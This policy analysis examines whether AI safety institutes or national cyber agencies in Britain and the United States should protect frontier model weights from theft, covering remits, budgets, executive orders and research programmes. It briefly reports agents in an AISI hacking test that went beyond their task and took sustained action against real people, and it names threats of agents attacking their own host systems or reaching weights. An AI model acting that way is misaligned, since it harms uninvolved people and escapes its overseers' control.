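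Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, which supports inspection, but by a body with legal powers. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a paper on how a government register of AI models could help with oversight, says that checking developers' security would require a team of cybersecurity experts or outside auditors. An institute could hire such people, but most of what they would check, such as who can enter a building or log in to a server, would be the same at a chip company.

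An inspector might still ask an institute to run a few specialised checks, such as whether the tools researchers use to study a model could leak its weights, or whether an AI agent working inside the company could get hold of them.

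## The case against, and the replies

Even a limited role in weight security would have drawbacks for a safety institute. Its staff might do the work less well than a cyber agency's staff would, and they would have less time to test models. Working closely with security agencies could make the institute more secretive and narrow its interests. The institute would also hold more information worth stealing.

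### Competence

Most ways to steal a model's weights involve passwords, suppliers or employees, which cyber agencies have dealt with for years. The agencies also know more about the attackers. Suppose a developer can afford to vet its staff more thoroughly or to check its suppliers' software, but not both. The better choice depends partly on which route foreign intelligence services are using, and much of the evidence on that is classified. An institute without that evidence could recommend the wrong one.

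The British government already has an official expert on AI security, the NCSC. As technology secretary, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the NCSC was the national technical authority for cyber security, "including AI", and that the institute would build on its expertise. But ministers also refer to the institute when answering questions about AI security. A parliamentary question in May 2026 was about the risks to British AI systems from poisoned data, model manipulation and compromised software suppliers. The minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described the institute as a centre of expertise on the most advanced systems.

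One reply is that a cyber agency can share its intelligence with the institutes, which already get some. CEPA, a think tank, counts access to national security information among the institutes' strengths as testers, and Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the British institute works with the national security community.

That may be enough for rating how dangerous a stolen model would be, since an agency can often describe the likely thieves and their budgets without revealing its sources. It is less likely to be enough during an attack, when the developer needs to know which accounts and machines the intruder is using, because those details can reveal how the agency found out. The NCSC also promises victims confidentiality, so it might need the developer's consent before telling the institute anything.

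Another reply is that ordinary security makes up a smaller share of the work at SL4 and SL5, where a developer may have to rewrite its machine-learning software or run the model inside special hardware. This is true, but it doesn't help the institutes much, because the people with those skills mostly work for developers and chip makers. These levels are also meant to stop attacks by states, so a cyber agency's intelligence is most useful there.

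The objection is therefore a good reason for a cyber agency to lead on weight security. It is a much weaker argument against institutes testing what a thief could do with a model, because cyber agencies have no early advantage in that work.

### Scarce staff

An institute with a fixed number of posts loses an evaluator for every security engineer it hires. How much this matters depends on the institute's size. The table compares the British and American institutes with their countries' cyber agencies. It also includes the cybersecurity programme at NIST, CAISI's parent organisation. The American budgets are for fiscal years, which begin in October.

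| Body | Staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million |
| NCSC | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| CAISI | Part of NIST's 93 AI posts; 34 more requested for 2027 | $11 million in 2026; $27 million requested for 2027 |
| NIST's cybersecurity and privacy programme | 199 posts | $88 million in 2026; $85 million requested for 2027 |
| CISA | 2,389 people in January 2026; 2,865 posts requested for 2027 | About $2 billion requested for 2027 |

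The NCSC is part of GCHQ, and there seems to be no recent official figure for the NCSC alone. The figures for CAISI and the cybersecurity programme come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Other official sources differ slightly. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) put CAISI's 2026 funding at $10 million, and *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put the 2027 request at $28 million.

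CISA's headcount comes from MeriTalk, and the number of posts requested comes from Cybersecurity Dive. The $2 billion budget figure is less certain. It comes from The Next Web's *Trump’s FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security* (2026), but according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the government's budget summary listed a cut of $707 million and the appendix listed one of roughly $360 million.

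A team of ten working on weight security would make up about 0.4 percent of CISA's January workforce, 5 percent of the posts in NIST's cybersecurity programme, and up to 10 percent of the British institute's technical staff. It would fill 29 percent of the new posts CAISI has asked for.

NIST's performance targets give a rough idea of what CAISI would lose. NIST expects the 34 extra posts and the extra money to raise the number of published evaluation reports in 2029 from five to 12. That is about one more report for every five posts, so losing a team of ten would mean about two fewer reports a year. The estimate is rough because some reports take far more work than others and the target leaves out tests that CAISI doesn't publish.

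Only two of the 34 CAISI posts are for specialists in cyber offence, who know how to break into systems. They would be an obvious choice to move to testing a developer's defences, but CAISI also needs them to test how well models can hack.

A bigger budget would help, and IFP, an American think tank, argues that the government could give CAISI the capacity it needs for the cost of one F-35A fighter jet. But money may not be the main constraint. Pay and benefits make up only about a third of the increase NIST has requested, and most of the technical posts would pay between $144,000 and $169,000 a year. Leading AI companies can pay people with the same skills several times as much. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI was already looking for outside AI experts as its work expanded.

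The objection depends on the security staff having to fill the institute's own posts. They could instead stay at a cyber agency, or at NIST's cybersecurity programme, and work with the institute on particular projects. Rating the danger of a stolen model is also a form of evaluation, so it takes few people away from that work.

Cyber agencies are short of people too, at least in the United States. In an August letter, five members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) told the government's audit office that CISA had lost nearly a third of its workforce. CISA announced plans in March to hire more than 300 people, but the budget request would remove 867 posts. Even after that cut, CISA would have more posts than it had staff in January. The Next Web reports that CISA no longer has its red team, which tested organisations' defences by attacking them. A developer that wanted an outside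 test of its weight security would need people like these.

The British institute faces a different kind of disruption, which would make this a bad time to give it a large new task. Andy Burnham's new government has decided to disband the science department that houses it. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, said such a reorganisation would take 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. He asked for reassurance that the institute could keep its momentum.

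Inspection would take up the most staff. RAND expects a single company at SL4 to have a security team about as large as the British institute's whole technical staff. An institute that tried to check several such companies would have few people left to test models. Research on weight security would need only a few people.

### Openness and breadth

The public knows what advanced models can do partly because institutes publish their findings. Work on weight security produces fewer findings that are safe to publish. The staff who do it may need security clearances and separate computers, and an institute with many such staff could become more cautious about everything it releases.

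There is little evidence that working closely with a cyber agency forces an institute to stop publishing. CAISI halted its public reports in 2026, so an institute's openness can't be taken for granted. But the British institute has worked with the NCSC and still publishes a lot, including a July 2026 comparison of the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, raised a different concern when the British institute changed its name in February 2025. Khlaaf (2025), AI Now's chief AI scientist, took the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI. Khlaaf argued that frontier models have security flaws of their own and that adversaries can extract sensitive information from their training data. Khlaaf welcomed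 signs that the British institute might investigate these risks, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to the approval of systems that were not ready. Khlaaf said the systems needed independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

Khlaaf's point about independence also applies to model theft, though Khlaaf wasn't writing about it. An institute that helps a developer protect its weights becomes partly an adviser to that developer. It may then find it awkward to report that the developer's latest model is dangerous, or that the defences it advised on are weak. A cyber agency also advises companies but doesn't usually have to judge their models. An institute could reduce the conflict by keeping its advisers and evaluators in separate teams, though both teams would still depend on the company's goodwill.

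The government argued that the institute could be narrower because other parts of government could deal with the rest. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and would set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. Kyle also wanted it to study harm that models could cause without a malicious user. He told Parliament that its work didn't centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. His department handled such matters through a fairness programme and its work on AI assurance.

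An institute of this size can reasonably specialise. Kyle's claim that these had always been its priorities is less convincing, because the institute's founding paper included tests for bias and manipulation.

Critics can also point to harms that the institute didn't prevent. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the House of Commons that the institute's analysis of models before release had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to UK Parliament records. But the problem is mainly that the institute can't block a release, however broad its remit is. Dodds went on to ask whether the voluntary approach needed a review.

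CAISI's work is narrow in a different way. In March 2026, NIST listed CAISI's five focus areas: helping AI spread through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). None is about bias or other harms to society. The last seems to cover model theft, but the other four have little to do with it. Removing weight security from an institute's work would therefore free some staff but wouldn't by itself bring back a broader agenda.

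The risk to openness is easier to deal with. A government could require the institute to keep publishing its evaluations and justify each exception, while a separate team handled any information that might help a thief.

### The institute as a target

An institute that can use several developers' unreleased models is worth attacking even if it never works on weight security. The most detailed study of this problem, by Hurel and colleagues for the British defence think tank RUSI, covers only non-government evaluators, but government testers often need the same kinds of access.

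Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of its internal workings or fine-tune it. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and full documentation. Deeper access allows better tests, but it also gives more to an intruder who takes over an evaluator's account.

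Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access would contribute to each type of security risk. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. A medium rating means the access helps an attacker but isn't the main route, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows the ratings most relevant to an institute.

| What the evaluator can use | Model theft | Accidental leak | Stolen login | Access left open too long |
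|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| The model's internals, to read | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| The model's internals, to change | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Every type of access to a model carries some risk. Permission to change the model is the riskiest overall, because an attacker could use it to insert a backdoor or remove safeguards. Even permission to query it gets a medium rating for theft, because it allows distillation.

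The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. But they give one real example of weights leaking after a company shared them with outsiders. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A case from August 2025 shows how an attacker can exploit a trusted outsider, though it did not involve evaluation. Hackers stole login tokens from a company whose chatbot connected to its customers' Salesforce accounts, and used the tokens to copy large amounts of their data.

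The study also found that developers and evaluators had no shared international standard for secure access, so developers decided case by case and their security requirements varied. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluators to have sufficient access, but "sufficient" has no agreed meaning.

Most of the remedies Hurel and colleagues propose would be familiar to any security team. Logins should expire automatically, evaluators should use hardware keys, and developers should log and review their sessions. Weights should stay in sealed environments that don't allow exports, and evaluators should pass a security assessment before they get access. The developer is responsible for the technical controls but shares responsibility with the evaluator for nearly all the procedures and contract terms.

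These measures answer much of the objection. An institute rarely needs its own copy of the weights, and can run many of its tests on the developer's machines. Hurel and colleagues also recommend that security concerns not hinder evaluations that matter for safety.

It is harder to protect what the institute learns. A list of a model's weaknesses remains useful to attackers after the institute's access has ended, and institutes have reasons to share such information with each other. An international network of institutes began work in 2024 with members including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to tell it. They would first ask whether the information was proprietary, and then whether a leak could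 help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. The answers lead to three groups:

- Share by default: lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, and definitions of AI incidents.
- Decide case by case: early research, the results of tests once a model is public, detailed testing methods, and forecasts of future abilities and risks.
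- Withhold by default: access to unreleased models, test results before release, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and proprietary information such as weights. An institute might still share some of this with a trusted ally.

The framework is tentative, and Thurnherr notes that its categories are broad. It also relies on the current relationship between institutes and companies. If companies had a legal duty to provide information, an institute would have less reason to worry about losing their trust.

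Much of what an institute would learn from inspecting a developer's security belongs in the third group, so inspection would give it more secrets to guard and little to share with its foreign counterparts. Even the more modest task of rating how dangerous a model would be if stolen creates a sensitive document. Thurnherr points out that an estimate of how someone could misuse a model may encourage a malicious actor to target it. A thief could also use an institute's list of the checkpoints that most need protection to choose which ones to steal.

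An institute can reduce this risk by staying out of weight security, but it can't avoid it, because ordinary model testing also requires access and produces sensitive results. If a developer protects a model at SL3 and the institute's staff can reach its internals from poorly protected laptops, a capable thief will try the laptops. Every institute therefore needs to protect its own access and test results about as well as the developer does, whatever its mandate on developers' weights. Most of this is ordinary security, so the national cyber agency is the obvious body to help with it and to check the institute's protections.

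## The United Kingdom: separate remits and a joint research programme

The British institute, AISI, has already had this kind of help. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. It paused its riskiest hacking tests while several of its teams, with support from the NCSC, improved security. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Some of the changes, such as tighter controls on internet access, were ordinary security measures. AISI also reconsidered how it designs its tests, which a cyber agency would be less able to do for it.

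Britain divides AI security in a similar way. The institute studies models, and the NCSC is the authority on protecting computer systems. This division comes from a ministerial statement, not a law, and the statement doesn't mention model weights.

### What the 2025 statement settled

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 and explained its remit to Parliament ten days later. The institute would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Kyle's examples covered people misusing models, for purposes from biological weapons to fraud, and harm that a model might cause by itself. He gave no example of a threat to a model itself, such as theft.

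In its press release on the renaming, the UK government ruled out a focus on bias and freedom of speech, and was firmer about this than Kyle was in Parliament. Critics attacked the choice. Neither statement of the remit excludes weight security, and one could read the remit as including it, because a thief could use a stolen model for any of the harms on Kyle's list.

But Kyle also called the NCSC the "national technical authority for cyber security, including AI", which most naturally means that protecting AI systems against intruders is the NCSC's job. Stealing weights from a server is a cyberattack, just like stealing any other file, so the NCSC should have the final say on technical advice about preventing it.

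Kyle didn't say whether AISI could do its own research on protecting weights, who should decide how much protection a particular model needs, or who should check that the developer provides it. The government answered the first question in January 2026, when it announced a research programme that includes both bodies. It doesn't seem to have publicly answered the other two.

A minister could change this remit with another statement, and it gives AISI no legal powers. In January 2025 the government still planned to place binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most powerful models and to strengthen the institute's role, according to its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that almost two years later, AISI still had no power to make companies share their models and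 relied on their goodwill.

Kyle named two other partners for the institute. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, would help the institute assess the risks of frontier models. The security laboratory LASR works on subjects closer to weight security, such as the cryptographic signing of weights. Kyle gave neither laboratory a role in defending developers' networks.

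### The code of practice and ETSI

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the institute's parent ministry, wrote the voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security. According to the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, DSIT based the code on guidelines that the NCSC issued in November 2023 with the American agency CISA and others, and that agencies from 18 countries endorsed. Much of the code's content therefore came from cyber agencies.

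DSIT consulted on a draft in 2024 and received 123 responses. Of those who answered the question, 80 percent supported DSIT's plan to write a voluntary code and then turn it into an international standard. Some respondents wanted mandatory requirements straight away. The draft had 12 principles, and DSIT added a 13th about the end of a system's life, which covers transferring a model to a new owner and taking it out of service. This principle matters for weights because someone who steals them can still run the model after its developer has retired it.

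The code mentions weights but doesn't specify what "proportionate protections" would be for a model that a foreign intelligence service wants. About a third of those who answered a question on the draft's level of detail thought it had too little detail. DSIT decided against adding more because it didn't want the code to be prescriptive. It commissioned a separate implementation guide from Kainos, a technology company, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version. The guide is meant particularly for small and medium-sized companies, whose problems are very different from a frontier developer's.

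AISI could help developers judge what protection is proportionate, but the government's account of how it wrote the code and guide doesn't mention any role for the institute in either.

DSIT submitted the code and guide to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis for a global standard. Some respondents would have preferred the government to concentrate on work by other standards bodies, the United States or the EU. The government chose ETSI because industry plays a key role there, its standards are free, and it usually works quickly. The aim was a baseline that any organisation developing or using AI could reasonably meet, which is far below RAND's higher security levels.

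### The joint programme on secure AI infrastructure

On 29 January 2026, DSIT, AISI and the NCSC issued a call for information for their joint research programme on secure AI infrastructure, meaning the computing environment where companies develop and run advanced models. One of the programme's stated aims is to develop new ways to protect model weights, so it gives AISI an official role in weight security, though only in research.

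The UK government named four threats: theft of models, including their weights; unauthorised access to sensitive data that AI systems process; attempts to change how a system behaves or disrupt its service; and actions by autonomous AI agents that could compromise systems and their security measures.

In the call, the government asked companies and researchers how they deal with these threats now and which technologies could help. It wanted to know how mature each technology was, what it would cost, how much it would slow a model down, and whether a data centre could add it later or would have to build it in from the start. It also asked who would buy stronger protection.

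The table lists the programme's eight initial research areas. The last column is our own judgement of the main expertise each one needs.

| Research area | What it involves | Main expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain solutions | Separating systems that have different levels of trust, and controlling what passes between them | High-security networks; how models serve users |
| Trusted computing | Producing evidence that machines run only approved hardware, software, weights and agent components | Hardware security; mathematical verification |
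| Digital rights management | Making weights harder to copy, and checking that a system runs the approved ones | Cryptography; secure software |
| Confidential computing | Protecting data while a chip is using it, including against leaks through signals such as timing | Chip design |
| Advanced cryptography | Reducing how much of the data and the model a computation exposes | Cryptography |
| Monitoring of AI interconnects | Spotting intruders who move between chips, machines and storage, or take data out | Network monitoring; how AI clusters run |
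| Observability | Collecting records from the whole AI system to find anomalies and respond to incidents | Incident response; how models and agents behave |
| Defence against adversarial machine learning | Preventing a model's answers from revealing the model or its data | Measuring what the answers give away |

By the working criterion set out earlier, only the last area clearly needs a safety institute, because researchers would have to query models and measure how much an attacker could learn, much as in the work on distillation. Observability partly needs one, since it is hard to recognise an agent's abnormal behaviour without knowing how it normally behaves. The other six mainly need security engineers, cryptographers and chip designers, some of whom must also know how a large model runs.

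The NCSC's experience is most obviously useful in the first area. Governments have long used cross-domain solutions to move information between secret and less secret networks, and the NCSC has published principles for designing them. In an AI data centre, such a device might let questions in and answers out while keeping the weights inside. This is hard to do for a model that serves millions of users, as the earlier example of a cap on outgoing data illustrates.

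None of the eight areas deals specifically with the fourth threat, an agent that attacks the systems it runs on. Trusted computing covers an agent's components, and better records would help investigators, but neither would show how far a capable agent could get. AISI already tests agents on simulated networks, so research on this threat would be a natural addition. The government said the areas might change in response to feedback.

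The programme also leaves out bribed employees, staff vetting and building security. That is reasonable for research on computing, and other UK bodies have experience with these problems. But even if a developer adopted everything the programme produced, an employee with legitimate access could still steal its model weights.

The government didn't explain how the three partners would divide the work. DSIT's interest was partly economic, since the programme is also meant to make Britain a trusted place to develop and run frontier AI. AISI's part may become clearer in the government's planned pilots, in which researchers would compare approaches in a controlled environment. Someone would have to check that a protected model still worked well, and AISI's staff already do similar measurements.

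### Since the call closed

The call closed on 28 February 2026. Respondents include HackerOne (*Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information*, 2026), CrowdStrike (2026) and the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group. The trade association techUK also invited its members to discuss the subject (*Member roundtable*). HackerOne and CrowdStrike sell security services, and the consortium exists to promote one of the technologies on the list. They know the field well, but the government can't rely on them alone to decide which areas deserve the most money.

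The government said it might publish a short summary of the responses. Its page for the call showed no updates by May, and no summary or pilot seems to have appeared since.

The new government broke up DSIT in July and moved the institute and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). DSIT's other functions went elsewhere, and by October the minister for cyber security was in the culture department. The published fact sheet doesn't mention the joint programme. AISI and the NCSC could continue it without DSIT, but someone has to take over its share of the funding and decisions.

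The government announced another £120 million for the institute itself in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly twice the institute's current annual budget, though the article doesn't give how many years the money covers. The government doesn't seem to have said whether any of it is for weight security.

The institute and the NCSC have begun to cooperate on other problems. Both took part in a pilot that used frontier models to look for flaws in government software, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran the pilot. In October ministers also asked the two bodies to work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains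 that such an incident could spread faster and further than those governments normally prepare for.

### Shared research, one operational authority

The British arrangement is sensible for weight security. If a foreign intelligence service breaks into a data centre in Britain, the developer needs one obvious agency to call, and the NCSC has the intelligence and the incident response staff. Research can involve more bodies because disagreements between them rarely cause urgent harm. AISI can contribute what it knows about models without building a second cyber agency.

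The main gap is that nobody has a clear public duty to say which models need the strongest protection. AISI and the NCSC may discuss this privately, with good reason, but AISI can only rate models it can test. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using the newest American models, and AISI had only recently resumed testing them in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If the United States blocked access again, the NCSC might have to advise on protecting a model whose abilities no British official had measured.

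Responsibility for standards is also becoming less clear. In September the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) will play a key part. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes how it will work with developers on practices that could later become formal standards, though AISI says it doesn't want to mandate requirements. Its advice could complement the general ETSI standard well if that standard set a minimum for everyone and AISI covered what frontier developers need beyond it. For model weights, however, it would be safer for the NCSC to write the controls and for AISI to say which models need them, because developers could otherwise get two sets of official advice about the same servers.

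AISI's vocabulary adds to the confusion because it uses "model security" for the strength of safeguards but, in the joint programme, uses "security" for protecting weights and the machines that hold them. A developer that discovers a theft will probably know to call the NCSC, but an MP or journalist could easily conclude from AISI's name and publications that AISI is responsible for guarding the weights.

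## The United States: a testing centre among security agencies

An American developer that discovers a theft deals with more agencies than a British one. CAISI, CISA and the NSA all have roles in AI security, and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, became the government's AI coordinator in October 2026. The White House changed the division of work between these bodies several times that year. Its main orders are public, but most accounts of the disagreements behind them come from officials who spoke anonymously.

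### The task list of June 2025

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, his department gave it six tasks, which MeriTalk lists:

- Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security.
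- Assess what American and foreign AI systems can do, and how international competition stands.
- Look for backdoors and other security flaws in rival countries' AI.
- Develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations with other agencies, including those for defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence.
- Represent American interests abroad on AI regulation and standards.

Model weights aren't on the list. Guidelines on the security of AI systems could cover them, but the evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. These are harms a model could help someone cause, not threats to the model itself.

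The main division of work comes from the word "unclassified," which limits the tests CAISI can lead. CAISI can give a model a set of hacking problems and publish its score, but it can't lead a test that compares the model's attacks with the NSA's secret tools or one based on intelligence about a particular foreign service. Such tests presumably belong to the security agencies, though the list doesn't assign them to anyone.

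The list doesn't prevent CAISI's staff from taking part in classified tests that another agency leads. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow for such tests, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The word therefore limits what CAISI can lead more than where its staff can work.

### The AI Action Plan

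The White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies, in July 2025. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, the plan gave CAISI seventeen tasks, ranging from the science of measuring AI to security research and national security evaluations.

The plan made the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies jointly responsible for helping leading American developers protect their AI from hackers, insiders and other threats. It also called for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and NIST, including CAISI, to jointly write technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

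CISA's part was closer to its usual work. Its parent department, Homeland Security, would set up a centre, with CAISI's help, for sharing information about threats to AI. CISA's guides to handling cyber incidents would also change to cover AI systems.

This is probably the strongest official claim CAISI has had to a role in weight security. But the plan didn't divide the work among the agencies it put in charge. In March 2026, NIST still listed protecting American AI from adversaries among CAISI's focus areas.

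### The order of 2 June

CAISI lacked stable leadership when the White House began to reorganise model testing. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as its head after four days, according to a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026). Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily.

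On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of a new classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking. Commerce, through NIST, is one of several parties they must consult. The order doesn't name CAISI.

A developer training a model that has become very good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies assess it with their classified tests, and the NSA's director decides after consulting officials including CISA's director but nobody from Commerce. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose together who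 gets early access, to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. A draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. The draft also left Commerce out of the consultations, so the department's position improved slightly before Trump signed the order.

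The new process covers only hacking. Biological and chemical weapons remain on CAISI's list, and the order assigns no other agency to test for them.

The order has little to do with weight security, although its opening section makes protecting American intellectual property from theft a national policy. A developer whose model is covered doesn't have to protect the weights any better than before, even though the NSA's decision would be a natural point at which to require stronger protection, since a model that is unusually good at hacking is also more attractive to thieves. The order's only specific security conditions for these models apply to the government's own access, which must include protections against intruders and insiders.

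Commerce still had other powers. On 12 June it restricted access to Anthropic's models, using what five Democratic senators called an "infrequently used authority" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Anthropic had to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). Developers could therefore face compulsory restrictions, even though an order ten days earlier had promised a voluntary process.

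### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days after the order, Trump addressed protecting developers in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of the memorandum is about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. In one paragraph, he directs the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to form partnerships with willing companies to help secure America's most advanced AI. The NSA is to work through its AI Security Center.

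These partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats
- testing defences together in AI red-team exercises
- helping to vet staff
- joint security research that companies can't do alone
- improving the physical and cyber security of data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

Most of this is ordinary security by the substitution test. It is also close to what outside experts say developers need to defend against foreign intelligence services. The red-team exercises and some of the research may require measuring what models can do, which is CAISI's speciality.

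The memorandum doesn't mention Commerce or CAISI. Press reports had said only that a section on AI threats left CAISI out. The memorandum doesn't name CISA either, though CISA's parent department has a role in other sections. CAISI was now not among the leaders of work that the Action Plan had assigned jointly to it and the security agencies.

A developer seeking help with weight security would now have good reason to contact the NSA first, although the memorandum doesn't forbid CAISI from helping. It directs agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies where practicable, and the Action Plan's tasks "remain relevant", according to NIST's page for job seekers.

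The memorandum also gave the security agencies work that overlaps with CAISI's testing. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI for national security. The memorandum replaced a 2024 Biden administration memorandum that had made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for developers' voluntary testing. CAISI still describes itself as industry's main contact, but now on Lutnick's authority.

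The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to form the partnerships. The memorandum doesn't require them to publish anything about the results, so outsiders may not learn which developers received help.

### The halt to public reports

In the week after the memorandum, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the new order. The article, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, and that the White House had also made CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. CAISI continued to test models internally.

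In her published comments, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the halt. She said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together.

The halt ended for some kinds of report. On 23 July CAISI and the British institute published a joint report on a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack that AISI also used to test GLM-5.2. On average it reached step 17, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The main findings give the American results only as averages, without naming the models, so readers learn much more about the Chinese model than about any American one.

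Khanna complained in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The Action Plan had told CAISI to study both and publish the results as appropriate.

### Who should lead the testing

Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to count for more in model evaluations, according to the Journal's sources. Their detailed reasoning isn't public, but there is a reasonable case for their position. The NSA knows more than a civilian tester about which attacks would work against a well-defended network. A public report on a model's hacking abilities could also show foreign intelligence services which model is most worth stealing.

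OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more money and responsibility. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing and already had relationships with leading companies. Some administration officials complained anonymously that the order had created a new group to do work CAISI already did. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, because security officials who judged a model dangerous might be more willing to delay its release than a civilian centre that relies on voluntary agreements. Its claim about CAISI's experience still seems fair, given how many evaluations the centre had already completed.

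The disagreement extended beyond companies and the security agencies. David Sacks, a White House adviser and venture capitalist, warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation, whoever ran it. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted federal agencies to lead the testing, with help from the national laboratories and experts in cyber security, biodefence and nuclear security, according to the committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

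Ted Budd, a Republican senator, proposed that CAISI and the NSA work together. In a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he called the NSA's expertise critical and listed technology theft by adversaries among the dangers. But he argued that publishing evaluations helps other researchers and warns American businesses about flaws in Chinese models, and he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

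Budd's proposal seems better than giving the whole job to either the NSA or CAISI. The NSA should lead on protecting weights, where knowledge of the attackers matters most. It has less of an advantage in testing models, especially for risks other than hacking. If only the NSA tested models, the public would probably learn much less about them. CAISI could publish general results and leave out details that would help an attacker.

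The administration has not published its testing framework, which might show how far it took this approach. CAISI has some role in the framework, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA in October.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and the vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, a defence undersecretary and the head of the government's personnel office. None of the four runs a body that mainly tests AI or defends computer networks, though Clayton oversees agencies with much of the relevant intelligence.

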